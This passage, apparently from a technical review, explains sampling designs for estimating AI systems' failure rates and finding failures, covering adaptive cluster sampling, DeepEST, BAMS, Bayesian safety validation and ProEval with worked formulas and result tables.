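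Analysts can also misjudge the direction of the bias. The 1997 survey in Galicia took more samples in the industrial north, so one might expect it to have favoured places with high lead levels. The model fitted by Diggle and colleagues implied the opposite, and lead levels in the 1997 samples were in fact lower in the north than in the south. Correcting for this raised the highest predicted concentration from 6.0 to 7.7 micrograms per gram. (The result depends on allowing the average lead level to change between 1997 and 2000.)

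Choosing tests by their likely results does not always cause this problem. Chipeta and colleagues show that the usual model-based analysis remains valid if the choice of each new site depends only on results already in the data. The analyst must keep all those results, and the model must be adequate. The raw average of an adaptive sample can still be badly biased.

Diggle and colleagues add that sampling stops being preferential if the statistical model includes the characteristics that explain both the choice of sites and the values. For example, an evaluator might use half the tests on billing disputes but choose those disputes at random, which a surrogate that includes the topic can account for. But if a tester picks billing disputes that look confusing, and the surrogate has no measure of confusion, the surrogate will overestimate the risk for ordinary billing disputes.

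### Three aims in an AI evaluation

For an AI system, inputs take the place of sites, and the distance between two inputs is how much they differ in meaning or form. Mapping failures requires predictions for untested inputs, which in turn require a similarity model. Estimating the failure rate is a third aim, because the rate is an average over the whole map, weighted by how often each input occurs.

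A different sample is best for estimating an average. When nearby values are similar, a sample spread evenly over an area estimates its average more efficiently than a completely random one. *Modernizing the design and analysis of prevalence surveys for neglected tropical diseases* traces this result to work by Bertil Matérn in 1960. For a failure rate, even coverage means testing each kind of input in proportion to how often it occurs, as proportional allocation does for strata. A common type of request needs many tests even if all its versions are close together in embedding space, while a large region of unusual requests may need very few.

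A surrogate-based evaluation needs all three kinds of information, even if the evaluator only reports a failure rate. If the kernel width is wrong, the map will be wrong, and the average calculated from it may be wrong too. The evaluator can reasonably start with a random sample from the input distribution, which gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate and a first, non-preferential fit of the surrogate, then add close pairs before using the surrogate to search for failures.

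For a language model, a close pair could be two wordings of the same request. Running each wording several times separates random variation from sensitivity to wording. If one wording always fails and the other always passes, failure rates become less similar quickly as wordings diverge. If both fail in about three runs out of ten, a difference between single runs of each is probably noise.

The spatial studies' range of 10% to 30% comes from simulated two-dimensional maps, so it can't be used to determine how many such pairs an AI evaluation needs. An evaluator may be able to run fewer of these tests by learning the similarity model from other systems' results on the same inputs, as *ProEval* does.

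## Can a sample follow the failures it finds and still give an unbiased rate?

If failures cluster, an evaluator who finds one will want to test similar inputs next. This makes the sample uneven, so the evaluator has to correct the raw proportion of failures for how likely the design was to reach each input. Survey statisticians developed these corrections to study rare animals and hidden groups of people, and software engineers later adapted them to neural networks. The corrected estimates are unbiased but often less precise than those from simple random sampling.

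### Adaptive cluster sampling

Thompson (1989), in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, proposed a design for populations such as rare birds, where most places have none and a few have many:

1. The researcher divides the land into squares and decides which squares count as neighbours.
2. The researcher surveys a simple random sample of n₁ squares.
3. Whenever a square contains birds, the researcher also surveys its neighbours. If those contain birds, the researcher surveys their neighbours too, and stops when only empty squares surround the group.

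In Thompson's illustration, an initial sample of 10 squares out of 400 grows to 45. An AI evaluator could do the same with inputs instead of squares and failures instead of birds.

Thompson calls a connected group of occupied squares a *network*. If the initial sample includes any member of a network, the researcher ends up surveying all of it. For a network of m failing inputs in a pool of N, the chance of this is

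α = 1 − C(N − m, n₁) / C(N, n₁),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimated failure rate is a sum over the networks found:

p̂ = Σ (m/N) / α.

Dividing by α makes up for the networks that the initial sample missed, so the estimate is unbiased however the failures are arranged. It stays unbiased when a language model's answers are partly random, provided the evaluator runs each input once and keeps the result.

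In a tightly clustered population, with birds in only 9 of the 400 squares, this design was 2.8 to 13.9 times as efficient as simple random sampling for estimating the average number of birds. Thompson also tried a version closer to pass/fail testing, which recorded only whether each square had any birds, in a population with 21 occupied squares. The last column shows the adaptive design's variance divided by that of a simple random sample of the same total size, so values above 1 mean that the adaptive design did worse.

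| Initial random squares | Average total surveyed | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 1.72 |
| 50 | 76 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 131 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 224 | 0.11 |

When the initial sample is small, α is about n₁m/N, so each network adds about 1/n₁ to the estimate, the same amount a single failure adds in a simple random sample of n₁ tests. The extra tests find more failures but add almost no information about the rate. They improve the estimate only if the initial sample is large enough to hit the same network several times. With a few hundred tests and a pool of many thousands, this happens only for large failure regions.

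Bird counts, unlike pass-or-fail results, vary within a network, so surveying the whole network gives a better average than surveying a single square. An evaluation that scores how serious each failure is might benefit in the same way.

The formula also ignores most of the empty squares around a network, because the researcher surveyed them only as neighbours. In *Adaptive cluster sampling, a quasi Bayesian approach*, Meeden and Qureshi (2024) argue that the usual estimator leaves out information from the design, and propose an alternative that uses it.

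### Adaptive web sampling

An evaluator who uses adaptive cluster sampling can't fix the number of tests in advance, and one large failure region could use up the whole budget. Thompson (2006), in *Adaptive Web Sampling*, avoids this by choosing one unit at a time. With probability d, the researcher follows a link from the units already sampled to a new one. Otherwise the researcher draws a new unit at random. If the sample so far has s units, the probability that unit i comes next is

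q = d × (links from the sample to i) / (all links from the sample to new units) + (1 − d) / (N − s).

The researcher divides each new result by q, much as in the LURE estimator described earlier. This estimate is unbiased only if d is below 1, because otherwise the design cannot reach units that have no link to the sample.

Thompson simulated such samples with data on 595 people in Colorado Springs who were at risk of HIV. On average, each person had drug-using relationships with 2.5 others in the data. In the adaptive samples the raw average was 5.5, because people with many relationships are easier to reach through links, but the weighted estimate does not have this bias.

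However, units with a very small q can push the estimated proportion above 100%. Thompson gives alternative estimators that always stay between 0 and 100% but have a small bias.

A simulated survey of ducks covered 20 of 50 plots, starting with a random sample and then following links with a probability of 0.9. The error was lowest when 13 or 14 of the 20 plots came from the initial random sample, and this design was about 75% more efficient than simple random sampling. Starting with fewer than five random plots gave too little information about the area as a whole. The data were again counts, so the gain may not carry over to pass/fail tests. Thompson also averaged the estimate over many orders in which the same plots could have been selected, which made it considerably more precise.

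### How DeepEST chooses its tests

Guerriero and colleagues adapted adaptive web sampling to image classifiers in 2021 and called their method DeepEST. The evaluator has a pool of N unlabelled images and can afford to label n of them. DeepEST needs a signal, available before labelling, of how likely the classifier is to be wrong. Guerriero and colleagues tried four:

- **Confidence** is the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen label.
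- **Distance** compares the network's internal activations for an image with its activations for the training images.
- **Rarity** measures how unusual those activations are, given the training images.
- The **combined** signal is confidence × (1 − distance), with distance scaled to run from 0 to 1. It is a rough estimate of the probability that the classifier is right.

The procedure is:

1. The evaluator computes the signal for every image and flags the suspicious ones. For confidence and the combined signal, these are images with a value below 0.7.
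2. The evaluator draws the first image at random and labels it.
3. For each later test, the evaluator makes a weighted draw with a probability of 80% and a simple random draw with a probability of 20%. Neither repeats an image.
4. The evaluator labels the image and records yₖ = 1 for a failure or 0 for a success, along with the image's selection probability qₖ.
5. Each draw after the first gives an estimate of the failure rate:

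zₖ = (failures found before draw k + yₖ/qₖ) / N.

6. The final estimate is the average of y₁ and all the later zₖ.

The term yₖ/qₖ is a *Hansen-Hurwitz* correction, named after the statisticians who introduced it in 1943. LURE uses the same correction at each draw.

The weights in DeepEST differ from Thompson's links in an important way. In their later DeepSample paper, Guerriero and colleagues define the weight of an untested image as its own suspicion score if that score passes the threshold, and zero otherwise. The weight does not depend on which images are already in the sample or whether they failed. The selection probability therefore simplifies to

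q = 0.8 × (image's score) / (total score of the untested flagged images) + 0.2 / (N − s),

where an unflagged image has a score of zero. On this definition, finding a failure does not make similar images more likely to come next. DeepEST finds clusters of failures only if the signal has already flagged them.

### DeepEST's results

Guerriero and colleagues tested five combinations of network and dataset, with pools of 10,000 images. They used 200 tests per sample and repeated each design 30 times. In the table, relative precision is the mean squared error of simple random sampling divided by that of the DeepEST variant, so a value above 1 means the DeepEST variant had the lower error.

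| Network and dataset | True failure rate | Failures found: random / confidence / combined | Relative precision: confidence | Relative precision: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST digits | 0.95% | 1.9 / 44.6 / 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| LeNet5, MNIST digits | 1.3% | 2.8 / 65.1 / 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 19.3% | 37.9 / 106.1 / 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 12.6 / 85.0 / 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
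| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 29.5% | 57.3 / 131.2 / 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The confidence variant was good at finding failures. On LeNet5, it found 65 of the 132 failures in the pool with 200 labels, while simple random sampling found about 3. But its estimates were less precise than those of simple random sampling on all five pairs. The combined variant found about 2 to 9 times as many failures as simple random sampling, and its estimates were more precise than those of simple random sampling on three pairs and less precise on two.

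With only 30 runs per design, some of these differences could be chance. If the errors are roughly normal, two equally precise designs can easily produce a ratio as low as 0.5 or as high as 2. The clearest results are that the confidence variant had poor precision on both VGG16 pairs and the combined variant had good precision on the other three pairs.

The threshold helps explain the difference between the variants. Both use a cutoff of 0.7, and the combined signal can never be higher than confidence, so the combined variant flags every image that the confidence variant flags, and usually others too. Fewer of its guided tests fail, but it leaves fewer failures among the unflagged images, which the design rarely tests.

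On ConvNet5, the confidence variant found between 44 and 46 of the 95 failures in most runs, which suggests that it tested nearly all the low-confidence images every time. Most of the other 50 or so failures were probably images the network labelled with confidence above 0.7. Guerriero and colleagues found that confidence was a much poorer guide to failures on CIFAR-100, where even confident answers were often wrong.

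### Why a surprising failure makes the estimate jump

Suppose the evaluator has tested 100 of 10,000 images and the next image is unflagged. Only a random draw could have selected it, so q is 0.2/9,900, or 1 in 49,500. If it fails, that step's estimate of the failure rate is about 495%. Averaging over 200 tests reduces this failure's contribution to the final estimate to about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points in a simple random sample of 200.

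A flagged failure adds far less to the estimate. If 200 flagged images with equal scores remain, each has a selection probability of about 0.4%, and a failure adds about 0.012 points. Finding 40 such failures would raise the estimate by only about half a point. The many failures that DeepEST finds therefore provide little information about how many it has missed. The estimate of missed failures depends mostly on the random draws, which number only about 40.

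The random share does limit the damage. With 20% of draws random, the variance can be at most about five times that of simple random sampling when failures are rare. (The confidence variant's mean squared error on VGG16 and CIFAR-10 was about seven times as large, slightly above the theoretical limit, so bad luck must account for some of it.)

A larger random share would reduce these jumps. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 inputs, 200 fail. The signal flags 200 inputs, of which 100 fail, so it misses half the failures. With 200 tests, different mixes would give roughly these results, ignoring the small effect of not repeating inputs.

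| Guided share of draws | Expected failures | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 14 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 23 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 52 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 81 | 1.58 |

An even split finds 13 times as many failures as simple random sampling with almost the same precision. Raising the share to DeepEST's 80% finds another 29 failures but increases the standard error by more than half. The best mix depends on how many failures the signal misses, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. Guerriero and colleagues acknowledge that the 80/20 mix and the thresholds may affect the results, and they recommend tuning both before using DeepEST on other data.

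### The DeepSample comparison

DeepSample (Guerriero et al., 2024), discussed earlier, compared DeepEST with seven other designs. DeepEST found the most failures in seven of nine combinations of dataset and signal. With the distance signal on handwritten digits, it found 73 failures in 200 tests, while importance sampling found 25 and simple random sampling 15.

But DeepEST and a design called 2-UPS gave the worst estimates. When DeepEST was guided by the rarity signal, its typical errors were 3.2% and 3.9% on two networks that predict steering angles for a car. The best design had a typical error of 0.4% on each.

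2-UPS sorts the inputs into ten groups by their signal, picks a group with probability proportional to the group's total suspicion, and then draws an input at random from that group. Its estimates jumped whenever it drew a failure with a misleading signal, such as an image that the classifier had labelled wrongly but confidently. On one digit classifier, 2-UPS had by far the largest root mean squared error, but its median squared error was similar to that of the other designs, because most of its estimates were fine and a few were far off. An evaluator who runs only one evaluation might get either kind of estimate.

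Larger samples didn't always seem to reduce the error of 2-UPS. In three cases, the error was larger with 800 tests than with 50, although in theory it should have been about a quarter as large. This is probably because rare jumps account for most of the error, and 30 repetitions are too few to measure how often they occur.

Importance sampling and a variant of it gave the best compromises between precision and failures found. The variant divides the pool at random into as many groups as there are tests, then makes one weighted draw from each. On a score that combined the two goals, importance sampling ranked in the top three in 23 of 24 comparisons, the variant in 22, and DeepEST in 6. Neither importance sampling nor the variant draws a share of its tests uniformly at random, so a failure on which the model was confident can get a huge weight. Such failures hardly ever appeared in the 30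 runs, so both designs may look more stable than they are.

### Operational testing of language models

Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, applied seven of these designs to DistilBERT, a small language model they used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. DistilBERT does not write text and is far smaller than current chatbots. The table shows the average number of failures in 200 tests when confidence guided the choice of tests.

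| Design | SST-2 (1,821 texts) | IMDb subset (3,000) | IMDb (50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 16.7 | 20.2 | 21.9 |
| DeepEST | 35.9 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Stratified sampling | 70.0 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| Importance sampling | 85.3 | 74.5 | 78.8 |

Importance sampling can draw the same text more than once, so its figures include repeats. With 800 tests on SST-2, it recorded 350 failures, although DistilBERT fails on only about 141 of the texts. A developer would get fewer distinct failures to study than the table shows.

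DeepEST can also run out of suspicious texts. On SST-2, it found 36 failures in 200 tests and 75 in 800, so the last 600 tests found about 39, roughly what random draws from the remaining texts would have produced. On the full IMDb dataset, it kept its advantage, with 305 failures in 800 tests.

DeepEST's estimates were much better here than in DeepSample. Asgari and colleagues found that most designs had similar errors and recommend DeepEST and importance sampling for evaluators who want both a rate and many failures. Stratified sampling had clearly larger errors. It used Neyman allocation based on how much confidence varied within each stratum, so it probably gave too few tests to the texts on which DistilBERT was confident. Fogliato and colleagues had the same problem with their image classifier.

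The paper's comparison of two signals, confidence and *entropy*, is harder to trust. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. SST-2 has only two possible answers, so entropy always rises as confidence falls, and the two signals rank the texts identically. Yet the grouped version of importance sampling found 50 failures on SST-2 when guided by entropy and only 13 when guided by confidence, fewer than simple random sampling found. One would expect this result if the program had favoured confident answers by mistake.

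The later study of code models by Asgari and colleagues combined 12 designs with 7 signals in 43,350 experiments for each budget. The combinations that were best at finding failures gave much less precise estimates than simple random sampling, so the good results on film reviews don't carry over to language models in general. Other work on language models, such as the active testing by Berrada and colleagues, has aimed only to estimate the rate. They also developed a way to estimate the error from a single run, which evaluators need because they don't repeat a real evaluation many times to measure its error.

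Operational testing also needs a pool that represents real use. Otherwise, the Hansen-Hurwitz correction gives an unbiased failure rate for the wrong input distribution. Estimating how people use a language model is still an open problem. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses benchmark datasets as a substitute and sets each dataset's share of the input distribution by its size. The paper cautions that this is suitable for comparing methods but not for real deployments.

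*Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) points out that developers can offset the high cost of labelling by reusing the labelled examples to improve the network. But once they retrain it on the failures they found, the old estimate no longer applies, and they need new tests to measure the new failure rate.

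## Can one learned model of the failures serve both aims?

DeepEST and similar designs estimate the failure rate from weighted test results, so one unexpected failure can change the estimate sharply. The evaluator can instead train a surrogate model to predict failures and average the model's predictions over the input distribution. The same predictions show where the system is likely to fail and can help the evaluator choose what to test next.

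The evaluator still has to decide which tests should train the surrogate, and whether to estimate the failure rate from its predictions or use them only to choose tests. Three systems built on Gaussian processes make these choices differently. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for aircraft software. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024) presents BAMS, which was developed at the robotaxi company Waymo. *ProEval*, published by Google DeepMind in April 2026, is a method for generative models.

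| System | How it picks tests | Where the failure rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian safety validation | Rotates among three rules | The surrogate's predictions, if the same input always gives the same result |
| BAMS | Reduces doubt about all inputs, then samples by predicted risk | Weighted test results |
| *ProEval* | Uses one rule for the rate and another for finding failures | The surrogate's predictions |

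### Rotating among three rules

Bayesian safety validation needs only a pass or a fail from each test. In every round, the evaluator runs three tests, each chosen by a different acquisition function, and then refits the surrogate. In the formulas below, f̂(x) is the predicted failure probability, σ(x) is its uncertainty, t is the round number and α is a constant.

- **Exploration** picks the input with the highest σ(x) × Q(x)^(1/αt). It looks for failures in places the surrogate knows little about.
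- **Boundary refinement** picks the input with the highest [ f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + 0.1 σ(x) ] × Q(x)^(1/αt). The product f̂(1 − f̂) peaks at a predicted probability of 50%, so this rule tests the edges of failure regions.
- **Failure sampling** considers only inputs whose predicted failure probability, plus a small allowance for uncertainty, is at least 50%. It draws one of these at random, in proportion to how often each occurs in use. This imitates the ideal proposal distribution for a system with fixed results, which contains only failures.

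The exponent 1/αt makes the input distribution matter less with each round. When α is 1 and one input is a hundredth as common as another, the weighting multiplies the rarer input's relative score by 0.01 in the first round, 0.63 in the tenth and 0.95 in the hundredth. Early tests therefore favour common inputs, and later ones cover the rest.

Moss and colleagues estimate the failure rate by dividing the input space into a grid of 500 by 500 points. The surrogate classifies each point as a failure or a success, and the estimated rate is the share of points classified as failures, weighted by the input distribution. The estimate does not require selection probabilities, but its accuracy is limited by the surrogate's accuracy.

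They tried the rules separately and together on an artificial problem with two square failure regions. Each run used 90 tests, and the results are averages over five runs. The error in the table is a percentage of the true failure rate.

| Rules used | Tests that failed | Error in the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 94% |
| Failure sampling only | 71% | 22% |
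| Exploration and failure sampling | 32% | 10% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

Boundary refinement on its own tends to keep testing one failure region and miss the other. All three rules together found about 27 failures per run, compared with 4 for exploration alone, and estimated the failure rate about as accurately. With five runs, the difference between 3.6% and 4.4% could be chance. The same tests serve both aims here because the system always gives the same result on the same input. The failure rate is then the share of use that falls inside the failure regions, so tests that locate the edges of those regions improve both the map of failures and the estimated rate.

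The main case study is a neural network that detects the runway in camera images while an aircraft is landing. The evaluators varied the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, and a flight simulator produced the images. They assumed angles near three degrees and short distances are the most common. Of 999 tests, 571 failed, and the failures fell in several separate regions. The estimated failure rate was 0.58%, so the same number of random tests would have produced about six failures.

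The estimate settled after just over 400 tests, but it could still be wrong, because an estimate can settle even when the surrogate has missed a failure region. The detector's true failure rate is unknown. On three artificial problems where the true rate is known, the error after 999 tests was below 1% of that rate. When Moss and colleagues trained the same surrogate on evenly spread or uniformly random inputs instead, the error was between 17% and 58% on two of the problems and between 0.3% and 10% on the third.

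All of these problems have only two input variables. A grid with the same spacing in six variables would need about 16 quadrillion points. An evaluator with a file of real inputs could average over the file instead of a grid, but the surrogate would still need enough tests to learn the shape of the failure regions.

Classifying each input as a failure or a success also gives a wrong estimate when results are partly random. If every request to a chatbot had a 10% chance of failing, the surrogate would classify none of them as failures, and the estimated rate would be zero. For such systems, Moss and colleagues draw inputs at random with probabilities that rise with the scores, then divide the total weight of the failed tests by the total weight of all tests. They tried this on a simulated navigation task that fails in about 4 of every 10,000 ordinary runs. About 9% of their tests failed, and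 their estimate of the failure rate varied less than an estimate from random runs.

### Reducing doubt about every input

Waymo's problem has many more inputs. Sinha and colleagues used 44,911 recorded segments of driving and simulated how the driving software would handle each one. They measured danger by the *time to collision*, how soon two road users would hit each other if they carried on as they were. They set a threshold so that 1% of the segments, about 449, counted as near-accidents. The surrogate predicts the time to collision from 12 numbers that summarise the road layout and traffic at the start of a segment. It then uses this prediction and its uncertainty to give every segment a probability r(x) of being a near-accident.

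The average of r(x) over all segments is an estimate of the near-accident rate, and ideally each new test would reduce its variance as much as possible. But the exact variance depends on about a billion pairs of segments, which is too much to compute for every possible test. Sinha and colleagues minimise an upper bound instead:

variance of the estimated rate ≤ Σ Q(x) r(x)(1 − r(x)).

The variance of an average can't exceed the average of the individual variances, because it equals the average covariance over all pairs, and the covariance of two outcomes can't exceed the average of their variances. A yes/no outcome with probability r of being "yes" has variance r(1 − r). This is 0.25 for a segment that the surrogate gives a 50% chance of being a near-accident, and about 0.01 for one that it gives a 1% chance.

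The bound can be very loose. It is exact if all the segments are certain to have the same outcome, but if the outcomes were independent, the true variance would be 44,911 times smaller. A test that greatly lowers the bound may therefore barely reduce the variance of the rate. The bound is still useful because r(1 − r) is also the expected squared error of the prediction for a single segment, so the right-hand side is the expected error of the whole map, weighted by use. In effect, BAMS chooses its training tests to improve the map.

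Before running a test, the evaluator can average over its possible results to calculate how much the test should lower the bound. Suppose 200 almost identical segments each have a 30% chance of being near-accidents. Together they contribute 200 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42 units of doubt, and one test could remove nearly all of it. Testing an isolated segment with a 50% chance could remove only 0.25 units. The rule therefore favours doubtful segments that resemble many others.

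BAMS also chooses between a full and a reduced simulator. The full one simulates a segment 32 times and takes the 25th percentile of the shortest times to collision. The reduced one uses only 5 of those 32 runs, so its result is noisier but takes 5/32 as much computation. For each possible test, the method divides the expected reduction in uncertainty by the computation required. The computation for 15 full tests would cover 96 reduced ones. An evaluator of a language model similarly chooses between repeating a few prompts many times and trying many prompts a few times each.

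### Results on the driving segments

Training the surrogate takes about 50 runs of the resource-intensive simulator: 20 on random segments, then two batches of 15 that the method chooses. The evaluator then draws about 2,250 more segments with probabilities proportional to r(x)^2.5, runs them in the same simulator and calculates an ordinary importance sampling estimate. The table gives the results of these further tests. *Relative variance* is the variance of the estimated rate divided by the square of the true rate.

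| How the segments get their scores | Recall | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.05 | 0.135 |
| Difficulty for earlier versions of the software | 0.05 | 0.054 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.10 | 0.044 |
| Surrogate trained on random segments, costly simulator only | 0.37 | 0.057 |
| Surrogate trained on random segments, both simulators | 0.46 | 0.014 |
| Surrogate trained on chosen segments, costly simulator only | 0.39 | 0.0097 |
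| BAMS (chosen segments, both simulators) | 0.51 | 0.0085 |

BAMS found about 230 of the 449 near-accidents, while random scores found about 22. BAMS had a relative variance of 0.0085, so its standard error was about 9% of the true rate, or 0.09 percentage points.

The comparison with random sampling exaggerates the gain in precision. In theory, about 2,250 simple random tests at a 1% rate have a relative variance of 0.044, but the reported figure is 0.135. It is probably higher because Sinha and colleagues gave the segments random scores and then sampled in proportion to them, which adds arbitrary differences in weight. Compared with a simple random sample, BAMS reduces the variance about fivefold instead of sixteenfold. That is still a large gain, and BAMS also finds ten times as many near-accidents.

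Much of the improvement in recall comes from having a surrogate at all. Training it on random segments raised recall to 0.37, and choosing the segments more carefully added only 0.02 with the compute-intensive simulator alone and 0.05 with both simulators. Careful choice mattered more for estimating the failure rate. With the compute-intensive simulator alone, it lowered the estimate's relative variance from 0.057 to 0.0097, although the 0.057 figure is uncertain.

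The results also show that BAMS found fewer failures in exchange for an unbiased estimate. Testing only the 2,250 or so segments that the surrogate ranked as riskiest would have found about 80% of the near-accidents, or 360 instead of 230. But those results could not have given an unbiased rate, whereas BAMS gives one even if the surrogate is wrong, because every segment keeps some chance of selection.

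An inaccurate surrogate can still make the estimate very imprecise, and the exponent of 2.5 increases this danger. At that exponent, a segment with a predicted risk of 1% is 100,000 times less likely to be drawn than one with a predicted risk of 100%. If the predicted risks were well calibrated, the best exponent would be one half, by the square-root rule for importance sampling. Sinha and colleagues chose 2.5 because it gave the lowest relative variance in a comparison. This suggests that the surrogate, with so little training, predicted far too high a risk for many safe segments. An evaluator who doesn't already know which inputs fail can't choose the exponent this way.

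BAMS also needs a graded measure of performance. The time to collision shows how close a harmless segment came to an accident, so the surrogate can learn from successes. A right or wrong answer to an exam question contains much less information, and Sinha and colleagues list purely binary results as a limitation. For a chatbot, an evaluator might be able to use severity scores from a judge as the graded measure.

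### Using the training tests in the estimate

The BAMS estimate leaves out the tests that trained the surrogate. In *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, Renganathan and Booth (2026) call such methods "two-stage" and object that they waste expensive tests. BAMS wastes only about 50 of 2,300 tests, but that loss would matter if the evaluator could run only 200 or 300.

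Their alternative is to draw every test from a known proposal distribution, so that each test both trains the surrogate and contributes to the failure rate estimate. The proposal favours inputs that are both common and likely to fail, and includes some draws from the input distribution. After each round, the evaluator refits the surrogate and updates the proposal.

Renganathan and Booth combine tests from different rounds by giving each test the weight Q(x)/ḡ(x), where ḡ is the average of all proposals so far, each counted in proportion to its number of tests. This average limits extreme weights, much as reserving a fixed share of tests for the input distribution does. If 200 of 1,000 tests come from the input distribution, no weight can exceed 5, even for a failure that a later proposal almost never selects.

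Continuing to draw some tests from the input distribution also ensures that the search eventually reaches isolated failure regions. Renganathan and Booth prove that the proposal approaches the ideal one as the number of tests grows without limit, but a sample of a few hundred can still miss a small region. The method also requires the probability of each input under both the input distribution and the proposal. An evaluator who picks from a fixed file can calculate these, but nobody has a formula for how often people will send a particular new prompt.

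### Bayesian quadrature

*ProEval* estimates the failure rate with *Bayesian quadrature*, which means averaging a surrogate's predictions and using the surrogate to work out how uncertain that average is. For a pool of M questions,

estimated rate = (1/M) Σ μ(xⱼ), and

variance = (1/M²) Σ Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where μ(xⱼ) is the predicted score for question j, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and k(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the remaining covariance between the scores of two questions. The double sum runs over all pairs.

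For example, a pool has 90 almost identical questions about refunds and 10 almost identical questions about passwords. A judge scores the severity of each error from 0 to 1. Before any tests, the surrogate predicts a score of 0.3 for each kind, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and treats the two kinds as independent. The standard deviation of the pool's average is then 0.18. If one refund question scores 0.5, the estimated average becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.48, and its standard deviation falls to 0.02, because the surrogate treats the scores of the other 89 refund questions as known. If the refund questions are less alike than the surrogate assumes, the estimate can be far off and the standard deviation will be much too small.

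For the next test, the estimation rule picks the question that lowers the variance most. The reduction from testing x is

c(x)² / (σ²(x) + noise variance),

where c(x) is the average covariance between x and all the questions in the pool. As with other rules based only on a Gaussian process's uncertainty, no test results appear in this formula, so an evaluator can choose all the questions in advance and run them at the same time. BAMS does respond to results, because they move its predictions towards or away from 50%.

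### Learning the surrogate from other models

A surrogate that starts with no information needs many tests. *ProEval* gives it a head start from the results of other models on the same questions. If N source models have answered every question and yᵢⱼ is 1 when model i fails question j, the starting prediction and covariance are

μ(xⱼ) = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢⱼ, and

k(xⱼ, xₗ) = 1/(N − 1) × Σᵢ (yᵢⱼ − μ(xⱼ))(yᵢₗ − μ(xₗ)).

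Suppose two of five source models fail only questions 1 and 2, and the other three fail only question 3. The new model's predicted chances of failing the three questions start at 40%, 40% and 60%. If it fails question 1, then, ignoring noise, the prediction rises to 100% for question 2 and falls to 0% for question 3. These predictions don't depend on the questions' wording, so the surrogate can connect questions that look unrelated but that the same models fail.

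Results from N source models can contain at most N − 1 independent patterns of this kind. With a dozen source models, about a dozen tests could remove nearly all the uncertainty the surrogate represents, whether the pool has 700 questions or 2,000. This helps explain why the method can need so few tests and why its uncertainty estimate may be too low.

The Google DeepMind researchers tested this on nine benchmarks, using 1% of the questions in each, or 7 to 20 tests. The table gives errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash in percentage points. The "new benchmark" column covers the case where no other model has results on the questions, so the surrogate starts at 50% for every question and measures similarity with text embeddings.

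| Benchmark | Random sampling | Other models' scores available | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (safety of conversations) | 10.0 | 6.7 | 26.0 |
| DIVE (safety of images) | 10.8 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| GQA (questions about images) | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 5.3 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (law) | 6.3 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no reasoning) | 6.2 | 1.1 | 13.4 |
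| SVAMP (reworded arithmetic) | 6.5 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| ToxicChat (toxic prompts) | 6.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

When it used other models' scores, the method beat random sampling on all nine benchmarks. For new benchmarks, it did worse than random sampling on three: DICES, StrategyQA and SVAMP. The 50% starting point probably contributes to the losses when the model seldom fails, because predictions stay near 50% for questions unlike any tested so far. The random sampling figures are averages over five runs, while each figure for the new method comes from a single run, so some of its smallest errors may be due to luck.

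In its main result, *ProEval* needed 8 to 65 times fewer tests than other methods to come within one percentage point of the true rate. When it used other models' scores, it often needed only one or two tests. After so few tests, most of the estimate must still come from those other models, which have already been tested on the whole benchmark. The researchers could also see when the estimate came within a point because they knew the true rate. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't use this to decide when to stop testing.

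They also prove that the estimate is unbiased, but in a different sense from importance sampling. The proof assumes that the scores of the new model and the source models all come from the same Gaussian process, whereas importance sampling needs no assumption about how models resemble one another. Under this assumption, the estimate agrees on average with the one an evaluator would get by knowing the process exactly. Their limit on the error is useful only when there are more source models than questions, but the experiments had 16 models in total and hundreds of questions per benchmark.

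### Unsuitable source models

The assumption fails badly for some models. On GSM8K, the estimate for Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, was off by 29.8 percentage points, while random sampling with the same budget was off by 6.3. In another experiment on GSM8K, the researchers trained the surrogate on different pairs of source models, and the worst pairs gave errors up to 100 times as large as those from the best pairs.

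The covariance formula suggests why a weak model can cause such a large error. If every source model passes a question, the starting prediction of failure is zero, and so is the question's covariance with every other question. Testing other questions then can't change the prediction. A new model could fail a hundred such questions, and the surrogate would still predict success on the untested ones. Since these questions also seem to have no uncertainty, the estimation rule gives no reason to test them.

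As a safeguard, *ProEval* groups models by their errors on other benchmarks and learns only from those in the new model's group. It gives no estimate if the group has fewer than three source models, which happened in 17 of 78 trials. The average error fell from 3.9 to 2.7 points. However, learning from all the other models gave an average error of 2.8 points and produced an estimate in every trial, so grouping helped little on average. Grouping also requires the new model's results on other benchmarks, which a newly trained model may not have.

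### Searching for failures and writing new tests

For discovery, *ProEval* uses a rule that does respond to results. It considers only questions with

μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ λ,

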